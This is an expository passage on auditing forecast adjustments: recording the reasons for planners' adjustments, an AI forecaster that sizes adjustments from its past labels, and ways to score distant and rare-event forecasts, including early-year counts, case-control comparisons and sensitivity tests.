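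Most of these studies could score only the total adjustment, because nobody had kept usable reasons for it. At three of the four companies in the original study, the software had a notes field, but planners used it too haphazardly to be able to explain their past adjustments from the notes. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every adjustment and reviewing the large errors. Structuring how planners make adjustments may also improve accuracy. According to the review in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024), Marmier and Cheikhrouhou guided planners through the likely effects of specific events, and in two case studies the resulting forecasts beat both unaided adjustments and the software alone.

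Because a forecast record has a separate entry for each reason, an AI forecaster can use its past results to choose the size of new adjustments. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts a statistical forecast of a quantity. The model gives each outside influence one of five labels, from a strong downward effect to a strong upward one, then chooses the size of the adjustment based on its earlier labels and adjustments. Similarly, before choosing a multiplier for a committee chair's support, a forecaster of yes-or-no events could check how often bills passed when it previously used a multiplier of 2.

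### Distant and rare events

When the outcome is decades away, an auditor can sometimes score the forecasts on their early years. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 unrelated events a 20% chance of happening within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, about 4 should happen in the first year and 21 in the first five. Seeing none in five years would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high. This doesn't work for events that need a long build-up, since the forecaster would expect a quiet first decade anyway.

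Intermediate steps can also provide evidence about an adjustment. The chair's support for the hospital bill should affect the committee's vote first, months before the whole legislature decides. If bills with that support do no better in committee than others, a multiplier of 2 for final passage is hard to defend. Better results in committee wouldn't be enough to justify the multiplier, because a chair may have great influence there and little on the floor.

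With rare events, large relative errors barely change the Brier score. A forecaster who gives 2% to events that happen 1% of the time scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who gives 1%. Counting how many of the events happen is more informative. Among 1,000 such forecasts, 10 events should happen if the true rate is 1% and 20 if it is 2%. Forecasters rarely have 1,000 comparable questions, so they usually have to rely on a longer history or a broader reference class.

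An auditor can check a multiplier for a rare event without waiting for new cases by comparing every known event with a sample of non-events, as medical researchers compare patients who have a rare disease with people who don't. The sample doesn't need to reflect how rare the event is. With the earlier co-sponsorship counts, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 2 runs from about 1.1 to 3.5. Those counts must come from cases the forecaster didn't use to choose the multiplier.

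For a single distant event with no close precedents, none of this gives a direct score. The auditor can still measure *c* on the forecaster's short-term questions and apply it to the long-term one as a sensitivity test. If a forecaster starts at 20% and multiplies the odds by 4, its estimate is 50% without the correction and 33% with a *c* of 0.5. Nobody knows whether a correction learned from questions about next week holds for 2050, so a reader should see both figures.
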